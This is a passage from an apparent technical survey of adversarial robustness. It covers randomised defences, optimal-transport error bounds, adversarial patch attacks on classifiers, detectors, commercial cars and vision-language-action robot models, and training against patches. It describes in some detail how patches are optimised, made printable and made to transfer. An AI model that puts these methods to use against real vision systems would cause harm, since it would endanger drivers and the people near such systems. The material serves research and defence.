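With three classes, a randomised classifier can beat every fixed one. Suppose one image from each class sits at a corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.55. The attacker can bring any two images together at the midpoint of a side, but cannot bring all three together, because the centre is 0.577 from each corner. A fixed classifier protects an image only if it gives that image's label everywhere the attacker could move it. It can do this for at most one of the three images, so its error is at least 2/3. If the classifier instead chooses at random between the two possible labels wherever two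 images can meet, its error is 1/2. The attacker can force an error of at least 1/2 on any classifier by moving each image to one of its two midpoints, chosen with equal probability.

### Equilibria with random strategies

Meunier and colleagues prove that the minimax and maximin values are equal when the defender can randomise over classifiers and the attacker over permitted changes. The result requires the loss to lie between 0 and some finite maximum, and to take the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. The error count for a continuous network meets these conditions, but cross-entropy has no finite maximum and would need a cap.

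Randomisation makes the average loss linear in each player's probabilities, as in the two-by-two game. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not have this effect, because the result is a third network that may behave like neither.

The theorem guarantees that an optimal attack exists, but only a nearly optimal defence. An exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. Meunier and colleagues note that the result extends to other compact Wasserstein sets, so it can also cover an attacker with a dataset-wide budget.

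In Kim and Kwon's penalised game, an optimal classifier and an optimal attack exist under mild conditions on the transport cost. If the cost rises smoothly, for instance as the square of the distance, some sequence of equilibria computed from growing samples converges to an equilibrium for the true distribution. Under a hard per-input budget, this convergence can fail, as their three-class example shows.

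Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, keep the per-input limit but also penalise the attacker, either for each image moved or for the distance moved. They prove that, even with two classes, the game then has no pure equilibrium, meaning that no pair of fixed choices is stable. They also prove that mixing any fixed classifier with a suitable second one lowers the penalised worst-case error.

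The reason is the attacker's penalty for each altered image. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 errors and the second classifier answers 20% of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier gains 0.2 errors, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker won't make it. An attack that fools only the first now gains 0.8 instead of 1. The defender gets this improvement without giving the attacker a reason to target the second classifier alone. But the second classifier's share has to stay below the penalty, so the benefit of this construction vanishes as the penalty approaches zero. This is consistent with Pydi and Jog's pure equilibrium for an attacker who faces no penalty.

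Pinot and colleagues prove that retraining against the current best attack always makes some other attack better. They conclude that no fixed defence can withstand every attack, but the theorem doesn't rule out a fixed classifier with a low worst-case error, which is what a defender needs.

### The lowest error that any classifier can reach

If two images from opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Any fixed classifier then gets at least one of them wrong, and a randomised one makes at least one error on average. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes:

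$$\text{lowest error}=\frac12\Big(1-\min_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|>2\epsilon\big]\Big)$$

Here π runs over all couplings of the two classes. The transport cost is 0 for a pair of images that the attacker can bring together and 1 for any other pair. With k images in each class, let m be the largest number of pairs that the attacker can bring together when no image belongs to more than one pair. The lowest error is then m/(2k).

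In an example with ε = 0.1, one class has one-pixel images with values of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, and the other has 0.20, 0.45 and 1.00. Pairing 0.10 with 0.20 and 0.35 with 0.45 gives two pairs, so any classifier must misclassify at least two of the six images under attack. Pairing 0.35 with 0.20 first would leave no second pair, so the algorithm has to search for the largest matching. A classifier that assigns values below 0.85 to the first class and values above it to the second achieves the bound, with exactly two errors.

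In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019), Pydi and Jog also express the lowest error as a transport cost and work out the best attacks and classifiers for several one-dimensional distributions. Their 2022 paper extends the result to classes of unequal size.

For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with the same spread and opposite means, Bhagoji and colleagues find the whole equilibrium. The attacker shifts each class by a constant towards the other, and a linear classifier is optimal. Suppose that 17 independent features have a standard deviation of 1. One has a mean of ±2, depending on the class, and the other 16 have means of ±0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can erase the 16 weak features completely:

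| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary data | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Best under attack (strong feature only) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

No classifier can get below 6.7% under attack, and reaching it costs about two points of clean accuracy.

### The bound on real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible error was almost always zero. The exception was ε = 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey and force an error of 50%.

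The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about 0.03, far below that point. Current networks' errors at this limit, about 25% for the best, therefore probably have little to do with images from different classes lying too close together. This is weak encouragement, because a bound of zero shows only that some function classifies these particular images correctly under any perturbation within the limit. That function could be a lookup table that is useless on new photographs. A larger sample would also probably contain closer pairs, which would raise the bound.

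Under ℓ2 attacks, the lower bound on error does rise with the attack budget, and Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the error of PGD-trained networks on the same images. The networks had 99.9% clean accuracy on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks and 97% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their errors were above the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training stopped converging beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

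The gap was widest on CIFAR-10, even though an attacker needs a much larger budget there than on the other two datasets to reduce any classifier to guessing. Poor generalisation can't explain the gap, because the comparison used the same images for the bound and the networks. The true gap may be wider, since PGD can miss successful attacks.

Drawing on similar formulas, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on adversarially altered data, which amounts to letting the attacker commit first. The two-by-two game shows a risk in this. When the attacker plays the equilibrium mix, both classifiers have an error of 35%, so training could return classifier 1, whose worst-case error is 60%.

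### Attacking a randomised defence

An attack on a randomised classifier has to average over the classifier's random draws, and averaging over too few makes the defence look stronger than it is. When the classifier is a small mixture, the attacker knows the weights and can compute the average exactly.

Pinot and colleagues did this for their own defence, which uses an adversarially trained network 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it uses a second network trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

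The 55% is doubtful because attacking only the first network should reduce accuracy more than the attack designed for the mixture did. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, it gets 42% of the images right under this attack. Even if the second network gets every image right, the mixture's accuracy is then at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. The same calculation for the largest ℓ2 budget, 0.8, gives at most 48%, but the reported accuracy is 53%. The mixture may still be somewhat more robust than a single network, but these tests overstate the gain.

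Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of ResNet-18 networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by a little over one point compared with a single network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting, and say the amount of computation required makes precise conclusions difficult. One would expect a small gain if adversarial examples transfer between the networks, because a mixture helps only when its members fail under different attacks.

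Randomisation also protects less if the attacker can try again. An altered image that fools the classifier half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Drawing one classifier at random and keeping it would prevent this, but an attacker who found out which one it was would again face a fixed classifier.

### Whether training finds an equilibrium

Gradient steps by both players may not lead to an equilibrium, even in the two-by-two game. If the defender adjusts the probability of using classifier 1 by gradient descent and the attacker adjusts the probability of attack A by gradient ascent, the probabilities circle around the equilibrium and drift outwards. When the players move simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, and error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.3% per step until one of the probabilities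 reaches 0 or 1.

PGD training avoids some of this by running many attack steps before each update. But neither PGD training nor WRM's convergence theorem guarantees finding the best fixed classifier, let alone an equilibrium.

For a mixture of L given classifiers, Meunier and colleagues have an algorithm that does approach the optimum. After T steps, the gap in worst-case loss is at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

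where M is the highest possible loss and δ is the error in solving the attacker's problem. With ten classifiers, M = 1 and a perfect attacker, getting the gap down to 0.01 could take 400,000 steps. The attacker's problem is usually NP-hard, so for neural networks δ is unknown. The guarantee also covers only the weights of the mixture and not the training of the networks in it.

Other methods search over more general random strategies. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), some earlier algorithms must store every past strategy of both players, which is prohibitive for medium-sized and large datasets. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) instead reduces the game to a finite table of known attacks and defences, which a linear programme can solve exactly. The solution is an equilibrium only for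 the attacks in the table, but an attacker may use others.

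## How patch attacks work

A patch attacker can freely change the pixels in one small region, so people can usually see the patch. But many systems label images without anyone looking at them, and a person who notices the patch may take it for an ordinary sticker.

### Earlier attacks on a few pixels or one region

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced an attack that limits how many pixels change instead of how much they change. It computes the slope of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel to build a saliency map, which shows the pixels that affect the label most. The attack produced the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 in a 28 by 28 image of a digit. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg note that these pixels are scattered over the whole image and look like noise to a person.

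Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel in each image. They searched for the change with differential evolution, which combines candidate changes to make new ones and keeps those that work better. The search needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. It found a change that caused a misclassification for 68.36% of the test images in the version of CIFAR-10 from the competition website Kaggle, and for 16.04% of those from ImageNet. The success rate on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the version. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle images, but 23% to 35% on the original ones.

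Other researchers attacked real objects. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues made glasses with patterned frames that caused a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for a chosen person. Each pair suited only one attacker's face. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made networks misread stop signs by putting stickers on the signs or covering them with a printed poster. Karmon and colleagues point out that both attacks alter prominent features of the object. The glasses hide the area around the eyes, and the stickers disrupt the coloured shapes that make up most of many road signs.

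### One patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch that doesn't depend on the object or the scene. Their patch operator A(p, x, l, t) takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at l. If m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere, and p′ is the transformed patch in its new place, the result is

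$$A(p,x,l,t)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p'$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. An image pixel of 0.3 under a patch pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.9, and pixels outside the patch keep their values.

The attacker wants one patch that produces the target label ŷ almost anywhere, so the objective is an average over random images, locations and transformations:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\ln \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

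Each training step pastes the current patch into random images with random transformations, computes the gradient of the average objective with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise that average. Athalye and colleagues had developed this technique, called expectation over transformation, to make objects that fool a network from many angles, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled a rifle.

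Using the logarithm favours patches that work consistently. Suppose one patch gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one place and 0.30 in another, while a second gives it 0.60 in both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.645, but its average logarithm is lower, at −0.61 compared with −0.51, so training would favour the second.

A universal patch can't do better on average than patches designed separately for each image, because the attacker commits to it before seeing the scene. Its practical advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects, and can share the design for others to print.

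Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier has to learn which object is most prominent. They therefore expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture.

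### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues tested patches with the target label "toaster" on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four conditions:

- **White-box ensemble:** they trained one patch on all five networks and averaged its success over the same five.
- **White-box single model:** they trained and tested a patch on one network.
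- **Black-box:** they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth.
- **Control:** they pasted in a picture of a real toaster.

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 random test images. The adversarial patches were far more effective than the picture of a toaster. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary of the white-box results, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign had to cover about 35% for a similar result.

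For a physical test, the researchers photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of the networks they had used to design the patch.

The patch transferred only weakly to Demitasse, a phone app for image recognition that Brown and colleagues had not used to train the patch. It had an effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that the patch might have worked better if they had optimised its colours for printing, as Sharif and colleagues did.

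### A smaller patch and the dispute over salience

Karmon and colleagues showed that a much smaller patch can work if it doesn't have to survive printing, rotation or changes of size. Their patches measured 42 by 42 pixels on a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and they kept them away from the main object. They also changed the objective so that training lowers the original label's score as well as raising the target label's score.

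They first designed a separate patch for each image and location, and let its pixels take values outside the valid range. In 79% of cases, the network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence. But shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

To make the patches transferable, the researchers trained them on random images and locations, as Brown and colleagues had. They then placed patches with valid pixel values in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. Inception v3 gave a wrong label in 78.9% of cases and the target label in 74.1%, but it was at least 90% confident in the target in only 28.3%. The patches worked only on the network used to train them. Difficulty also varied by target. "Volcano" was much harder than "baseball", perhaps because a volcano has a global structure that is difficult to fit into a small square.

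Karmon and colleagues dispute the salience explanation. They took patched images and used gradient steps over the whole image to restore the original label, or to move away from the target label. They looked for the 42 by 42 window where these steps had changed the pixels most. If the patch dominated the network's decision, one might expect that window to overlap the patch.

The most active window rarely overlapped the patch. They overlapped in less than 1% of cases when activity was measured by the largest change to a single pixel. When it was measured by the total change, they overlapped in under 0.2% of cases for patches with unrestricted values and about 5% for patches with valid values. A random window would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the 5% figure is slightly higher than chance would predict.

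This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A gradient shows which small changes would correct the label, but the error may have a different cause. If a patch raises the target class's score so strongly that small changes to its pixels barely matter, the gradient will be larger elsewhere, even though covering the patch would restore the correct label. The patches often contained fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class, which fits the idea that they act as concentrated versions of it. The experiment does show that a defender can't rely on large gradients to locate a patch.

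### Patches against object detectors

Patches trained on classifiers usually fail against object detectors, according to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022). A detector proposes many regions of an image and labels each, so the attack has to affect many regions at once. Brown and colleagues had expected this.

DPatch, by Liu and colleagues, is trained on an object detector and attacks the positions and labels of its bounding boxes together. It transferred between datasets but worked only in digital images. Lee and Kolter found that its pixels could take values outside the valid range, so the patch was not a real image. Their own version worked in real scenes, and they claimed it withstood changes in lighting and position. Sharma and colleagues report that patches trained on detectors have less effect on objects farther from the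 patch, and that larger patches are stronger. A patch can therefore affect the detection of objects it doesn't cover, which the salience explanation alone would not predict.

### A benchmark of ready-made patches

Designing a patch for every new network takes a lot of computation, and a badly tuned attack makes the network look safer than it is. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, therefore made ten fixed patches, each with a different target label, and pasted them into 5,000 test images each. The patches measure 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. The researchers trained them on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet with random rotations and shifts, and then tested 127 networks. The table gives some of the results:

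| Network | Role or training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a patch | Target label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Used to design the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Used to design the patches | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary training | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | Ordinary training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
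| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | Adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Yalniz, better of two | Much more training data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained networks almost never gave the target label, but the patches still lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Training against small changes to the whole image therefore gave some protection against patches, though Pintor and colleagues found that it gave less than it did against the attacks used in training. The network trained on much more data lost only 6.4 points, even though it had no adversarial training. Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, did not generally help.

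These accuracies are upper bounds, because an attacker could design a new patch for the specific network being tested. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the patches hiding part of the object, since they land within 68 pixels of the centre in each direction. The rate at which the network predicts the attacker's chosen label is a less ambiguous measure of the attack, because covering an object would seldom produce that label by accident.

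### Matching feature distributions

A patch that pushes images across one network's decision boundary may fail on a network whose boundary lies elsewhere. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, aim instead at the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes from an image before choosing a label. They train the patch to make the features of patched images look like those of genuine images from the target class:

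$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,l}\big[W_2^2(\mu_{p,t,l},\ \nu_{\hat y})\big]+\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

Here μ is the feature distribution of the patched images, ν is that of the target class, and TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The Wasserstein distance measures how close the attacker is to the goal, rather than limiting the changes to the image as it does in WRM.

An earlier method pulled all the features towards a single target image, so its success depended on which image the attacker chose. Matching the features to a whole distribution avoids that choice. Suppose each image has a single feature, with values of 0.1 and 0.5 for two patched images and 0.3 and 0.9 for two target images. The pairing with the smallest average squared distance matches 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.5 with 0.9, giving a distance of 0.10. Training the patch lowers this distance without forcing both patched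 images to the same point. Real networks have many features, so a faster version of the method projects them onto 500 random lines and solves this one-dimensional problem on each.

The researchers tested patches 70 to 90 pixels on a side, placed so that they didn't cover the object. The table shows the share of images that the networks gave the target label, averaged within each family of networks. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and compute how much each should influence the others. The other families are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image.

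| Patch | Older convolutional | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown method, trained on older networks | 36.6% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Brown method, trained on Swin | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Optimal transport (faster version), trained on Swin | 25.2% | 8.9% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 45.3% |

The optimal-transport patch is the only one of the three that transfers well to both kinds of network. It averages 22.6% over the families, compared with 15.5% for the best Brown-method patch, trained on EfficientNet. Training the optimal-transport patch on several older networks together gave worse results than training it on Swin, so the choice of source network matters as well as the objective.

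Patches designed on other networks lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 65.4% to 57.7%, but again rarely made them predict the target label (0.7% of the time).

### From digital images to printed patches

In most of the results so far, the attacker digitally edits the image that the network receives. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with a physical attacker, who controls only objects in the scene and cannot access the camera or its data.

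Printing changes a patch's colours, and lighting, shadows and camera angle further change how it looks. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes three common remedies. Expectation over transformation includes such changes when training the patch. A non-printability score penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. A total variation (TV) penalty favours smooth patterns, because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately.

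Labarbarie and colleagues measured what remains of an attack after printing. They trained patches on Swin with the target label "bird house" and tested them in three ways. They pasted them in digitally, then printed and scanned them before pasting them in, and finally filmed them next to a real banana, cup and keyboard. The success rates on other networks were:

| Method | Digital | Printed and scanned | Filmed |
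|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1.3% | 1.1% | Under 2% |
| Single target image | 8.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| Optimal transport (exact version) | 20.0% | 12.6% | 29.3% |

Printing and scanning the optimal-transport patch reduced its success rate by over a third. The rate was higher in the filmed test, but that test used only three objects, while the other two used a large set of photographs, so the difference doesn't show that the patch works better in a real scene. The methods rank in the same order in all three tests.

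### Robots

Recent work uses patches to attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. A typical model passes the image through a vision network into a language model, then converts the output into actions. The patch stays in view while the robot moves, so it has to work over many frames and from changing viewpoints. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) searches for a universal patch of limited area, averaging over camera images and placements much as Brown and colleagues did.

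*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that targets the model's internal representations instead of a particular movement. The patch weakens the match between the image and the instruction, and makes the representation of the patched image as different as possible from that of the clean one. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or the robot arm beforehand. The patch substantially raised the rate of failed tasks in LIBERO, a standard robot simulation, but this evidence is only digital.

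*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch attack that significantly lowered success rates both in simulation and on real robots. Earlier attacks depended on the attacker seeing the robot's whole run in advance. Here the attacker sees only a short part at the start, designs a patch from it and can't change the patch afterwards. The patch disrupts the model's recognition of the objects named in the instruction and makes the robot's path more curved, so that errors build up.

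Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the robot take a chosen action whenever a natural-looking patch is in view. The attacker can't alter the model, its training data or the instruction, and in the black-box version can only submit inputs and observe the predicted actions.

### Commercial cars

An attack that succeeds on a research model may fail against a finished product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks on four recent car models from major brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The attacks, which include Eykholt and colleagues' method, are meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public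 detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked in every run, both on the same car's stop sign function. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars tested here. The tests took place in bright sunlight at 5 mph, so they provide little evidence about other driving conditions.

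Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. After detecting a sign for one second, they still registered it a minute later, and they deleted it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works independently at each with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden throughout in only 12% of approaches. Storage helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one detection is enough. With a success rate of only 10% at each of the same 20 moments, that attack would work in 88% of approaches.

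When the researchers took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even with white-box access. But memory can't explain why all the failed attacks on the road failed, because the one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful combinations were against a car that had it.

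## Restricting the Wasserstein attacker to a region, and training on patches

WRM penalises a change by its size, wherever in the image it occurs, while a patch attacker can change one region freely and nothing else. Sinha and colleagues, citing Brown and colleagues, remark that their framework also covers changes to "a small fixed region of an image" if the transport cost is infinite outside that region. They report no experiment with such a cost and don't work out its consequences. The calculations that follow are not theirs, but they need only the definitions of the cost and the robust surrogate.

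### A cost that confines the attacker

Let R be the set of pixels in the region. The cost of changing a labelled image (x₀, y₀) into (x, y) is

$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x_0\|_2^2 & \text{if } y=y_0 \text{ and } x=x_0 \text{ outside } R\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No finite gain in loss makes up for an infinite cost, so the attacker never touches a pixel outside R. The surrogate becomes a maximum over the region's pixels alone. If the mask m is 1 inside R and 0 elsewhere, each step of WRM's inner search changes the image x to

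$$x+\eta\,m\odot\big(g(x)-2\gamma(x-x_0)\big)$$

The rest of the training algorithm stays the same, and the convergence theorem still holds. Sinha and colleagues already prove a version for an attacker who can't change labels, which treats the label as a fixed part of each example. If we also treat the pixels outside R as fixed, the theorem needs the loss to be smooth only in the pixels inside R.

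Confining the attacker to a region can also relax the condition on γ. Suppose the loss is 2ab for two pixels a and b. The loss curves upwards when both pixels increase together, so the penalised loss is strongly concave only if γ exceeds 1. If the attacker can change only a, the loss is linear in a, so any positive γ is enough.

The remark is therefore correct for a fixed region. Restricting the attacker adds less protection than one might expect, because an unrestricted WRM attacker could already make all of these changes at the same transport cost. An ordinary WRM certificate also covers them, as long as their average cost is within its radius. The restricted cost can only tighten the bound.

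### Unknown places and shared designs

A fixed region suits a stationary camera with a single poster in view. The patches of Brown and colleagues can appear anywhere. To cover this, the defender has to let the attacker choose the region from a set 𝓡 of possible places, and the surrogate for an image becomes the highest of the surrogates for the separate places:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \phi_\gamma^{R}(\theta;z_0)$$

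A 5 by 5 patch fits into a 32 by 32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 places. With a high enough γ, the objective at each place still has a single peak, so 784 searches find the exact maximum. At 15 steps each, this takes 11,760 gradient computations per image, instead of 15 for a single search. A 50 by 50 patch in a 224 by 224 photograph has 30,625 possible places.

The convergence theorem no longer applies, because two patch locations can tie for the highest surrogate value. A training step against a patch at one location may then make a patch at the other more harmful, as in the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues.

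Brown and colleagues also use the same patch on every image, while the Wasserstein attacker can use a different patch on each. Suppose patch A causes losses of 3 and 1 on two images, and patch B causes losses of 1 and 3. Either patch alone gives an average loss of 2, but an attacker who can choose a patch for each image gets an average of 3. Protection against the Wasserstein attacker therefore extends to universal patches with the same transport cost, but the defender trains against a stronger attacker than necessary. No choice of transport cost can correct this, because the cost depends only on one original image and its altered version, so it can't be used to require the same patch on different images.

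### The size of a patch

The larger obstacle is how much a patch changes the pixels it covers. A 5 by 5 patch on a colour image sets 75 values. If each changes by 1, the ℓ2 size of the change is √75, or about 8.66. Bai and colleagues allowed 0.5 in their ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10. An order-2 budget of 0.5 across the dataset permits an average squared change of 0.25, which is enough for such a patch in only 1 image in 300.

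A change of 1 in every value is the extreme case, in which black becomes white or white becomes black. Painting a mid-grey area in pure black and white changes each value by 0.5:

| Patch | Values | ℓ2 change, extreme case | Images within budget | ℓ2 change from mid-grey | Images within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 75 | 8.7 | 1 in 300 | 4.3 | 1 in 75 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 13.9 | 1 in 768 | 6.9 | 1 in 192 |
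| 50 × 50 | 7,500 | 86.6 | 1 in 30,000 | 43.3 | 1 in 7,500 |

A defender could choose a much larger radius, but this requires a low penalty γ. On MNIST, where images are greyscale, turning a 5 by 5 square from black to white has a squared ℓ2 cost of 25. At the main training penalty of about 0.37, WRM's attacker does this only if it raises the loss by more than 9.2, which means lowering the correct label's probability to about 0.0001. At half that penalty the threshold is 4.6, but the attacker's problem had by then lost strong concavity on more than 10% of the images. That figure is for attacks on the whole image, and strong concavity might hold at a somewhat lower γ when the attack is restricted to a small region.

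Strong concavity is in any case poorly suited to patch attacks. Unless γ is barely high enough for strong concavity, WRM's attacker hardly changes images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. But patches also have to work on these images, such as the banana photograph that VGG16 labelled with 97% confidence. Training under the conditions for WRM's guarantee would rarely include a successful patch on such an image.

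The certificate has the same problem. With the MNIST penalty, it provides no information about errors once the radius reaches 1.9, which is enough to turn a 5 by 5 square from black to white in about one digit in 13.

Another way to describe a patch is to make every change inside the region free. Each image then gets its own worst patch, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{R\in\mathcal R,\ p}\ L\big(\theta;\,(1-m_R)\odot x+m_R\odot p,\ y\big)\Big]$$

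where p ranges over all valid pixel values. A fixed charge for each patched image would keep a dataset-wide budget, so that a budget of 0.05 would let the attacker patch one image in twenty. Neither cost adds any curvature inside the region, so WRM's guarantee disappears, and what remains is adversarial training with patches in place of small changes. The three studies of patch training discussed next use no transport penalty, so they do not show whether one would help.

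### Training on rectangles

Brown and colleagues had warned that defences against small changes might not withstand patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this with digital versions of three physical attacks: patterned glasses, stickers on stop signs and universal patches. They also proposed a training method, whose attacker places a rectangle on each image:

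1. Slide a grey rectangle over the image and keep the place where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it.
3. Train the network on the result, with the correct label.

Searching with a grey rectangle avoids a separate PGD run for every position. On the 224 by 224 face images, the rectangle moved five pixels at a time, which gives a 70 by 70 square 961 possible positions. A faster version ranks the positions by the squared gradients inside the rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only in the top 30.

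The table gives accuracy on photographs of ten people, with universal patches covering different shares of the image. Both training rectangles covered about 10%:

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 81% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ up to 16/255 | 94% | 48% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Randomised smoothing, σ = 1 | 99% | 62% | 36% | 25% | 16% |
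| Rectangles, 100 × 50 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 24% |
| Rectangles, 70 × 70 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 63% | 44% |

On faces, the two standard defences did worse than no defence against patches of 5% and 10%, though both helped on traffic signs. The ℓ∞-trained face network that got 34% right with a 10% patch got 84% right under a PGD attack of 4/255, so its training had worked against the kind of attack it was designed for. Training on rectangles gave little protection against the same PGD attack. Those networks got between 0.4% and 3.4% right, about the same as the ordinary network's 1.7%.

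Rectangle training also helped against stickers of a different shape. On 40 stop signs under a 1,000-step sticker attack, accuracy was 25% with ordinary training, 42.5% with ℓ∞ training, 62.5% with smoothing and 90.5% with rectangle training. On traffic signs in general, the best rectangle-trained network was 92.5% accurate, compared with 98.7% for ordinary training. Using the faster search raised this general accuracy to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on the attacked stop signs to 84%.

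### Patches that move

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, point out that Wu and colleagues tested with universal patches, although a patch designed for each image is stronger. Rao and colleagues' attack designs a separate 8 by 8 patch for each 32 by 32 image and keeps it off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it doesn't hide the object, which leaves 336 possible positions. After every gradient step on the patch's pixels, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the shift that raises the loss most, if any does.

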